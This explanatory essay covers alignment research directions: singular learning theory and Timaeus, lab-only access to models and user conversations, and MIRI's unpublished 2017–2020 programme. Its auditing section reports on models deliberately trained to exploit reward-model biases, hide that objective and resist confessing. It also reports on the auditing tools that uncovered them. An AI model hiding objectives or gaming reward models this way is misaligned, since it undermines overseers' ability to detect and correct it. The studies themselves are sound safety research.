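Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that came to AI alignment through people trained in algebraic geometry, which hardly anyone else in the field had studied. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students over two decades for models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can produce exactly the same predictions. In 2023 a small group of mathematicians and physicists proposed using the theory to study how networks acquire their abilities during training. It is not yet clear whether the theory can do what its supporters hoped, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is now in everyday use.

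### How a geometer came to alignment

Many theorems in a statistics course assume that changing a model's parameters always changes its predictions. Neural networks break this assumption. In a common type of network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction the same. The best parameter settings then form a curve or surface instead of a single point, and the surface can cross itself or have sharp corners. Mathematicians call such places singularities, and algebraic geometers have long had tools for handling them. Watanabe's 2009 textbook used those tools to work out how Bayesian learning behaves when the standard theorems fail.

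Daniel Murfet had spent decades on algebraic geometry and the mathematics of string theory, most recently at the University of Melbourne. The Go-playing program AlphaGo and an early paper on how networks improve with scale persuaded him that deep learning had serious scientific content, and he looked for a way to study it with the mathematics he already knew. He told Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that when he first opened Watanabe's book he thought geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics, and put it away. When he came back to it, Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators were almost the only people working on singular learning theory.

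Murfet knew the mathematics but did not at first see what it could do for alignment. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel emailed to ask. Murfet overlooked the first message and, when Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, answered that he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. He changed his mind after reading more about the problem, and by the middle of 2023 he had sketched a way to study how structure forms inside a network, by analogy with the development of an embryo. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students turned the sketch into a programme called developmental interpretability, and the research group Timaeus launched in October 2023 to pursue it. Murfet told Filan that the move used his "comparative advantage in theory and mathematics", but he might never have made it if Gietelink Oldenziel, who knew about alignment, had not kept writing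 to him.

The group's largest claim concerned training data. Developers mostly try to make a system behave well by adjusting the data it learns from. Murfet worries that some patterns, such as arithmetic or planning, explain so much of the data that they become more deeply embedded in the network than the good behaviour. In unfamiliar situations, the good behaviour may then be the first thing to fail. With a theory of how data produce internal structure, developers might be able to predict which patterns will survive. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares the present with the early days of steam power, when preventing disasters required a scientific understanding of the engines. The group's more immediate aim was to build instruments for detecting when a new structure forms during training.

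### The learning coefficient

The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters near a solution. Suppose a model has ten parameters and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rises in proportion to the sum of their squared distances from the solution. Then λ is 10/2 = 5. If the loss depends on only eight of the parameters, the other two can vary freely and λ is 4. A direction in which the loss rises more slowly, as a fourth power instead of a square, contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2.

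The general definition uses volume. Take all the parameter settings near the solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and let ε shrink towards zero. Apart from a logarithmic factor,

volume ≈ c × ε^λ

for some constant c. With two parameters u and v and a loss of (u + v)², the loss is zero all along the line u = −v. The settings with a loss below ε form a strip around that line, and the strip's width is proportional to the square root of ε. Cutting ε to a hundredth makes the strip a tenth as wide, so λ is 1/2. If the data constrained both parameters separately, the area would fall to a hundredth and λ would be 1.

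For a Bayesian learner, Watanabe's results imply that after n samples the posterior probability of the region around a solution is roughly proportional to exp(−F), where

F = nL + λ log n

L is the solution's average loss per sample, and the logarithm is natural. F is the free energy, and a lower value means a more probable solution. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, an older formula, uses half the number of parameters in place of λ. In a neural network λ can be far smaller than that, so the complexity penalty may be modest even for a very large network.

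Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, while solution B is more accurate, with a loss of 0.09, but has a λ of 10.

| Samples | F for solution A | F for solution B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | A |
| 6,000 | 617.4 | 627.0 | A |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 | About equal |
| 8,000 | 818.0 | 809.9 | B |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 992.1 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 8 log n, at about 7,100 samples. Because F appears in an exponent, small differences in it make large differences in probability. At 6,000 samples A is about 15,000 times as probable as B, and at 8,000 B is about 3,300 times as probable as A. The learner therefore switches almost completely from A to B over this range, although both losses stay the same. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

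The formula omits terms that grow very slowly with n or not at all. If those terms favoured A by 10 units, the switch would come at about 8,200 samples instead. So even someone who knew L and λ exactly for both solutions could misjudge when the switch happens. For a real network, nobody knows the λ of a solution that training hasn't reached yet.

Engineers also train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating. Gradient descent starts from one parameter setting and repeatedly adjusts it slightly to lower the loss, whereas a Bayesian learner weighs every possible setting at once. Murfet told Filan that nobody had rigorously justified applying predictions about Bayesian learning to gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still lists this as "a central open question". The case for using the theory on real networks therefore depends on experiments.

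### Looking for stages in training

Working out λ exactly is impossible for most networks, so the experiments needed an estimate. Lau and colleagues supplied one in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Their method shakes the trained parameters with random noise, while a restraining term pulls them back towards where they started, and records how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the shaken settings − loss of the trained setting)

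β sets how strongly the data constrain the network's parameters against the added noise. If the parameters can change in many directions without raising the loss, the noise raises it only slightly and the estimate is low. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies the method to parts of a network, such as a single attention head, which carries information from one word to another.

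The best-known early experiment is *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), by Hoogland, Murfet and four others. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and tracked the estimate throughout training. One transformer had about three million parameters and learned from ordinary text, while others learned to solve regression problems. The language model's training divided into four or five stages. It first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the same passage. Liam Carroll, one of the six, emphasises that the method finds the stages without relying on anything specific to the model or its data.

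The loss curve showed little sign of most of these stages. Murfet conceded to Filan that some faint bumps are visible to anyone who knows where to look, and other researchers had earlier noticed the bump that accompanies pattern continuation. The larger weakness is that the researchers identified the stages afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, points out that most of the evidence for the learning coefficient comes from matching its changes to events already known from finished training runs. Nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened.

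In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had applied its techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". By 2026 researchers had used them on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. But the estimate depends on how far the shaking can move the parameters. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the region it covers should be large enough to capture the whole of a solution's neighbourhood but too small to include the neighbouring solutions. Nobody had a good way to check whether the region was the right size in a large model.

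The most demanding test so far is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). They used Pythia-1B, a public language model with a billion parameters, whose developers released 154 training snapshots. The model had to close nested brackets in the right order, and with four types of bracket the finished model succeeds about 60% of the time. Ji and colleagues first disabled or altered parts of the network to find which ones the task depends on, and identified a circuit with five stages. They then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components. Earlier work on models of this size had no independently identified circuit to compare its estimates with.

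They found that the usual settings moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. The estimate then describes a wide area around the trained network, and much of that area consists of networks that compute something else. When they restrained the weights enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected little except the restraint. This makes earlier estimates from large models hard to interpret, and suggests that Timaeus considered its concerns about tractability settled too soon.

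Ji and colleagues therefore sampled only within a region where the predictions remained intact, and compared changes in geometry there with changes in how much the model's answers depended on each component. For the total curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises summed over all directions, the median correlation between consecutive snapshots was 0.51. Much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the constrained directions was more informative about individual components, but did not track a component's growth once it was part of the circuit. So the geometry contains information about which parts of the network matter, at least on this one task, but measuring it is far from enough to detect a new ability on its own.

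*Patterning* (2026) takes the more ambitious approach of working out what training data would produce a desired structure, rather than what structure some given data produced. It relies on susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data. Several algorithms may fit the training data equally well, and under the theory a Bayesian learner will favour the one with the lowest λ. Changing the data to raise or lower each algorithm's λ should therefore change which one the network learns. Such interventions are better evidence than matching stages after the fact, because they can visibly fail. They are also closer to what Murfet originally hoped for.

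### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had earlier studied why neural networks generalise, attended a workshop on the theory in June 2023 and published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* later that year. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and training usually finds one that does well on new data, even though most would do badly. Some introductions to the theory gave the impression that it explains why. The reasoning was that a Bayesian learner ends up at solutions with a low λ, a low λ seems to mean a simple function, and simple functions tend to predict well. Skalse accepts the first step, given enough data, but argues that the theory doesn't guarantee the second. Whether a low λ goes with a simple function depends on how the parameters determine the function, and Watanabe's theorems apply to well-designed and badly designed models alike.

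His example is a model with 15 parameters that fits fourth-degree polynomials:

f(x) = θ1 + θ2θ3x + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x³ + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15x⁴

Skalse claims that, given the single data point (1, 1), this model will favour x⁴ over simpler curves through the same point, because more parameters can vary without changing x⁴. This seems to be a mistake. Specifying any fourth-degree polynomial fixes five coefficients and leaves ten directions free, and if the data determine the whole polynomial, λ is 5/2 for all of them. However, changing the coefficient of x⁴ to 1 − θ³ produces the effect he wanted. The loss then rises only as θ⁶ near θ = 0, where the model includes x⁴, but as (θ − 1)² near θ = 1, where it leaves x⁴ out. The first adds 1/6 to λ and the second adds 1/2, so a Bayesian learner with this model will tend to keep the x⁴ term even though it doesn't need it.

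Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ in Skalse's example, but he granted that such models exist. In his view, λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a particular model, not simplicity in general. He separated the question of how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on the data people actually give them. He thought the theory was close to answering the first, setting aside doubts about gradient descent and finite data, but far from answering the second. Skalse responded that this was exactly his criticism.

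Murfet also admitted that he had met people who believed the theory had settled the second question, and that its supporters' introductory posts hadn't done enough to prevent this. He said the theory's value for now lay in understanding phase transitions and the emergence of structure. Skalse had already said in his post that it might help with these.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores how parameters determine functions. λ depends on that relationship, as well as on the data and the prior. Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected error, beyond what is unavoidable, approaches λ/n as the number of data points n grows. Foré is right about this, but it doesn't answer Skalse's question, because the theorem gives the expected error only once λ is known. Somebody still has to show that networks have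 a low λ on natural data.

Another participant in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* suggested how to do that. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data, and we fit them with a network that has four. The spare unit can vary in many ways without affecting the predictions, which lowers λ. So if data from small networks count as simple, larger networks will learn simple data more easily. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network. The argument does depend on that assumption, but any explanation of why networks succeed in the real world needs some assumption about the world. Skalse's own explanation assumes that real problems tend to have simple solutions.

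The dispute over data is harder to settle. Skalse points out that older theories already guarantee good generalisation for any reasonably well-behaved learner with unlimited data, so the open question is why networks do well on limited data. Murfet answered that only experiments can show how much data the free energy formula needs, and that the formula had worked surprisingly well in a small model. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formula's errors at finite data could be enormous in a network with very many parameters. Skalse is not worried about the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, because he thinks the two behave alike in practice. Murfet takes the gap more seriously, and his work would suffer more from it.

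### How much of this needed the geometry

Murfet had a comparative advantage rather than private information. Watanabe's book had been available since 2009, but judging whether its contents mattered required mathematics that takes years to learn, and Murfet had already learned it for other reasons. The years of study required help explain why the direction remained neglected.

Some of the later results do need a background in algebraic geometry. Miki Aoyagi used a geometric derivation to find the values of λ for deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network, and Murfet says he lacks a clear conceptual picture of one part of it. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) deals with singular points, where an existing formula doesn't directly apply and can give values far from the known ones. Someone without that background would be unlikely to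 find these results or notice that the formula was misleading.

The experiments, by contrast, depend little on algebraic geometry. The noisy sampling method behind the estimate dates from 2011 and requires none. Ji and colleagues show that when the loss is quadratic, the estimate reduces to half the "effective number of well-determined parameters" that David MacKay had defined by 1992. Their two main measures of the bracket circuit, total curvature and the count of constrained directions, both come from the Fisher information matrix, a standard object in statistics. A capable statistician could have tracked either one through training without having heard of Watanabe. The theory did give people a reason to take these measurements, and it predicted that they would find abrupt changes. But no one has yet shown that it improves much on ordinary curvature as a way of measuring what happens inside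 a large network.

The skill has spread quickly since 2023. The summer lectures are free online. Carroll, who wrote his master's thesis under Murfet, later built safety tools based on the theory at another institute, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), by Ji and colleagues in a computer science department in Los Angeles, applies the theory to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Skalse had suggested that the theory might explain grokking.

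The field has since attracted funding. Murfet gave up his academic post in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded a non-profit in June 2026 called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. The founders, who include Hoogland, aim for 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution has nearly 30 staff and early funding of $160 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The funding is only weak evidence for singular learning theory, because Resolution is backing a range of approaches and expects that any of them could fail. But a newcomer who knows algebraic geometry would now have far more colleagues than Murfet had when he started reading Watanabe's book. The remaining opportunities for such a person are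 mostly in proving theorems, since the exact value of λ is still unknown for most deep networks used in practice.

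## Model access and private data

A few years of study can teach someone the algebraic geometry that Murfet brought to alignment, but it can't give an outsider access to a commercial language model's training records or its conversations with customers. Alignment researchers at the companies that hold this material can therefore pursue directions that outsiders cannot. Researchers have tried to measure how much such access helps by hiding something in a model and testing who can find it, and with what tools.

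### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* with colleagues in March 2025. They had trained a model to pursue an objective while concealing it, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

The objective was to please the reward models that stand in for human judges during training. Reward models make systematic errors, and a language model can learn to exploit the errors instead of giving better answers. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a replica by following the same three stages:

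1. Train the model on documents, written for the purpose, that describe 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or use unnecessary decimal places.
2. Train it to act on most of these biases, leaving five out.
3. Train it to withstand attempts to make it confess.

The replica also exploits the five biases left out of the second stage, which suggests that it learned a general goal, not just specific behaviors.

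*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the original model's objective. This shows that people can uncover a hidden objective without knowing what they are looking for, but four teams are far too few to show what kind of access they need. Even if the team that failed had less access than the others, that could be chance. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance it would be that team. Detecting an improvement in the success rate from 35% to 58%, with an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, would take about 75 teams with each kind of access. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts, and nobody can play the same game again once they know the answer.

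Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the game, since an agent can start afresh repeatedly. Its agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine activity inside the network. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, so the success rates may overstate their ability. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not.

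The replica shows how much a tool's value depends on the model. One way to get past a model's training in concealment is to make it write something other than an assistant's answer. Marks and his colleagues had the original continue a passage describing an assistant's strange behaviour, and 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the reward models' biases. At that rate, 40 samples would have a 99% chance of including at least one such clue. Sheshadri and colleagues tried the same technique on their replica and got almost nothing. They found an internal feature that was active when the replica exploited a bias, but they ran no game, so they don't know whether it would have led a team to the answer.

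### A larger test of access

*AuditBench* varies access directly and on a much larger scale. Its researchers trained 56 models, each with one hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) and two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

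| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second AI model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

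The three best tools require control over the exact text that the model continues, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide, but they don't require access to the model's internals. Tools that read or alter internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. An agent can waste effort on misleading evidence. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

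These results may understate how much access to internals would help a skilled person. The agent could use raw text completion but never did in two-thirds of runs, and it did much better when a second model did that work for it. An expert, or a more capable agent, might also get more out of the internal tools. The results could also overstate the benefit, because the researchers planted each behaviour by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces inside a network than a fault that develops by itself.

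*AuditBench* did not test access to training data, but one of its cases suggests why the data would be valuable. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. But another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool worked by recovering a little of the training data, which somebody inside the company could have read directly.

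Special access is least useful for faults that show up in ordinary use. The *AuditBench* agent reliably detected flattery and self-promotion by chatting. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar experiment on medical models with planted biases. Agents' success depended heavily on the bias, and they found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Agents without internal tools were more likely to find a bias the more often the model put it into words, with a correlation of 0.79. To use its access well, a laboratory should therefore look for faults that seldom appear in what a model writes.

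### Conversations that outsiders cannot read

Some questions concern a model's users more than the model. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to learn how often an AI assistant might disempower people, by which they mean leading them to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. An example of the third is someone who sends their partner a message Claude wrote and then wishes they had trusted their own instincts.

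A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment, and for conditions that might make it more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. It then summarised what had happened, and software grouped similar summaries so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's conversations.

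Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. In 0.048% the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% to have acted against their values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

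The classifier's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. On a four-level scale this is a lenient test, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would pass whenever the human rating was none, mild or moderate. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates. The differences between subjects are large enough to hold despite considerable error, but the rates for severe cases could be fairly inaccurate.

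Anthropic also had half a million conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. But users who had acted against their values, and often regretted it, gave lower ratings. This suggests that training models on users' immediate approval will not reliably discourage disempowering answers. When the researchers repeatedly chose the answer that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest in 360 invented conversations, the frequency of disempowering answers changed little.

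An outside group with a public model and a public reward model could run a test like that last one. Sharma and colleagues also published their rating prompts so that others could study other assistants. An obvious dataset to use them on is *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of a million conversations from people who shared their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses 100,000 of them. If severe distortion were as common there as on Claude, a sample of that size would contain about 76 cases, enough to study. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) similarly applies prompts from earlier large-scale research to WildChat, though it warns against treating the results as nationally representative.

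Outsiders therefore have enough conversations, but they come from unusual people. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later version of WildChat with Microsoft's private records of its Copilot chatbot. By the end of the periods they studied, 55.3% of tasks in WildChat involved generating text, against 11.6% on Copilot. Simple factual questions made up 16.6% of tasks in WildChat and 49.2% on Copilot. Copilot was part of a search engine, so it isn't typical either. But they found that WildChat contained far too many expert users, and that automated requests had swamped ordinary conversation in its later months. They discarded all WildChat data from September 2024 onwards, including the conversations with the newest models.

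*ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that people chose to make public through a link. It covers several companies' chatbots, but less than 1% of its conversations are with Claude. Someone who has confided in a chatbot during a breakdown is unlikely to publish the transcript. Outsiders can use such collections to look for kinds of harm, or send the same messages to several models and compare the answers, but they can't estimate how often each kind of harm occurs among ordinary users.

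Anthropic's access also had gaps. It keeps most conversations only for a limited time, so it had to study trends using conversations that users had rated. Disempowerment became more common in these conversations during 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people were changing or different people were giving ratings. They also examined each conversation in isolation. Hicke and Tomlinson could follow about 12,000 Copilot users over six months, and found that individuals barely changed their habits. Most of the overall change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. If the same is true of Claude users, the rise in disempowerment is more likely to come from a change in who was giving ratings, although the products and the behaviour measured are quite different.

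Both studies relied on a comparative advantage. Only Anthropic and Microsoft can repeat the work on new conversations, and others hadn't done it because they lacked the data. People can sometimes get access by joining a company temporarily. Rebecca Hicke, of Cornell University, did her study as an intern at Microsoft, and two of the four researchers on the Claude study were from outside Anthropic.

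### How long the advantage lasts

If a project needs only a capable model, a laboratory's advantage disappears quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap in May was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so four months may understate the lag.

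Other measures also suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and some of these companies run them badly.

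Even eight months is short compared with many research projects. If a laboratory passes over a direction that requires only today's best model, outsiders can start on it four to eight months later with an equally capable open model. By pursuing it, the laboratory would mainly bring the result forward by that much, though the months would matter more if automated researchers greatly increased the pace of work. But a study of the laboratory's users' conversations might never happen unless the laboratory did it. Researchers inside a laboratory therefore have good reason to prefer the second kind of project, even if the first looks somewhat more promising.

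Outsiders with an open model can also examine its internals, which customers of a closed model cannot. The replica of Marks's model and most of the *AuditBench* results use Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that was well behind the frontier by then. The replica appeared nine months after the original paper, with all its training data, so anyone with enough computing power can now repeat that part of the work. But developers who release a model's parameters rarely release its full training records, and waiting four months won't change that. User data lose value as models and habits change, but the company collects new data every day, while a public collection has to be assembled again.

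### What outsiders are better placed to do

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. In 2026 it gave $7.5 million to independent alignment research. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, in which OpenAI explains why, argues that laboratories are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing, but that in many kinds of useful inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". OpenAI wants outsiders to work on conceptual and theoretical questions, especially ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working as models grow.

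This makes economic sense even if a laboratory's theorists are as good as anyone outside, because working on a proof takes them away from records that only the laboratory can read. But laboratories may not leave the right things to outsiders, since some directions may be commercially unattractive to them. Anthropic published its finding that users tend to approve of potentially disempowering conversations, but a company also has an interest in giving customers what they approve of, and nobody outside can check the ratings. Companies also can't read their rivals' conversations. A university group that persuaded volunteers to donate their chats from several assistants could therefore compare the companies in a way that none of them can.

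OpenAI's money went to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025. The fund offers researchers in any discipline up to £1 million, and its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. OpenAI lists computational complexity, economics, game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography among the fund's subjects. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute invites proposals from anyone who sees a connection between their research and its list of open problems.

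The invitation suits people who, like Murfet, know a subject that the field lacks but may not see at first how it applies. A published list of problems helps because a cryptographer, for example, can check it for familiar problems before deciding to change fields. The fund also offers some projects expert support and computing, which may help people who have only some of the knowledge they need.

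The fund leaves outsiders more dependent on laboratories for money than for access. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers, and OpenAI's contribution of about £5.6 million equals roughly a fifth of the first round. OpenAI says its grant has no influence on which projects the fund selects. Even so, a researcher whose work might embarrass a laboratory has reason to prefer a funder that no laboratory backs.

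*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so over 700 proposals received nothing. Many may have deserved rejection, but OpenAI says its grant allows the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already judged to be high quality. If so, some of these directions were neglected only because they lacked funding.

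## MIRI's unpublished research programme, 2017 to 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had enough money to spend several years on an unusual idea. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and his colleagues were among the first to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In 2017 they began a new research programme, and in 2018 they announced that they would keep most of their results private. At the end of 2020 they said that the programme had largely failed.

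### A different foundation for AI

Nate Soares, who directed MIRI, described the programme without technical details in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). Developers make today's AI systems by gradient descent, which can produce a capable network without anyone understanding how it works. Soares thought that a very powerful system made this way would be too opaque to align, however much people improved the robustness of current systems. MIRI wanted a new basis for building very powerful systems, one that people could understand and direct from the start. Its researchers also looked for parts of thinking that a computer could carry out transparently, and tested some alignment problems in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic.

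The research aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were muddled about infinity, but later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that any student can now learn. Soares believed that people in AI were still muddled about what it means for a system to optimise something, or for its designers to aim it at a goal. He expected small groups to clear up such muddles and the rest of the field to learn from them.

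According to Soares, nobody else was working on this important problem in the same way because most people who worried about advanced AI were doing outreach, or choosing technical problems partly to draw others into the field. He made an exception for a few researchers such as Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. He wrote that MIRI's comparative advantage lay in working directly on the central problems.

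MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by its fundraiser in late 2018. One of its recruits was Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer. Its spending rose from about $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019 and just over $7.4 million in 2020. These totals cover everything MIRI did, including moving staff out of the city during the pandemic, so they give only an upper limit on the new programme's cost.

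### Why MIRI kept its results private

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first prominent research organisation in the field to stop openly publishing all its findings. Soares gave safety as one reason. An insight about alignment might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. Publishing that method makes calculations more trustworthy without making computers faster. But the insight might instead resemble probability theory, which became central to the development of machine learning. It could take years to find out which, so he preferred to wait before publishing. MIRI researchers had also noticed that they avoided ideas that might prove dangerous, and said they thought more freely at retreats where they had agreed to share nothing.

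Soares also had reasons for keeping research unpublished that had little to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time, and few outsiders had shown much interest in the ideas MIRI had already published. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting would be harder, donors would struggle to judge whether the work deserved support, and MIRI would lose useful criticism from researchers elsewhere. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruiting, but did not expect to offset the loss of criticism or donors.

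Readers of the forum LessWrong discussed the policy under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). Ben Pace thought it sensible for a group that cared only about making progress, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the value of learning to work alone. But he called the policy a very bad way to build a field. David Manheim said people in biosecurity face a similar problem, because discussing how to prevent an attack can give somebody the idea for one. He said that having to keep what they think separate from what they say is a real burden. Donald Hobson was concerned that future recruits would have less to learn from, and suggested posting even rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related questions, could see why MIRI might be right but didn't want to spend years rediscovering what it already knew.

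### The programme ends

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. They had been moving too slowly, given how hard they thought alignment was and how soon advanced AI might arrive. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the work, and the rest looked for something new. MIRI kept publishing some theoretical research and remained pessimistic about the approaches popular elsewhere.

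By the time Malo Bourgon published *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and MIRI had turned to policy and outreach. Soares had said in 2018 that outreach was not MIRI's comparative advantage. A commenter wondered whether people hired for their technical ability would be any good at it.

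### What MIRI claimed to know, and what it claimed it could do

MIRI based its case for the programme on a view of what alignment requires and a claim to have the skills to provide it. Much of the argument for that view was public, including why MIRI thought gradient descent would lead to trouble, and most AI researchers who had read it carried on with other work. To that extent, MIRI didn't have private information. It disagreed with other researchers about evidence they all had, and their disagreement was a reason for it to be less confident.

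The private information was the new technical ideas and the experience of working on them. Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, had begun a forerunner of the programme about three years before the update, and Soares was encouraged that the work kept leading to exciting new lines of inquiry. This is weak evidence, since people who enjoy a subject will often find exciting questions in it whether or not the research proves useful. Suppose 90% of good programmes and 60% of bad ones still seem this exciting after three years. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5. With the invented figures used earlier for unexplained neglect, that would raise the chance that the direction is good from 2.7% to 4%.

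New ideas also tend to look better than old ones because fewer people have criticised them. A year earlier, in an online discussion of MIRI's published work, a commenter had worried that Christiano's rival approach seemed more promising only because it had received much less scrutiny. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise because he was already writing code that others could examine. MIRI's new ideas had received less scrutiny than its published work or Christiano's approach, and outsiders had no code to examine.

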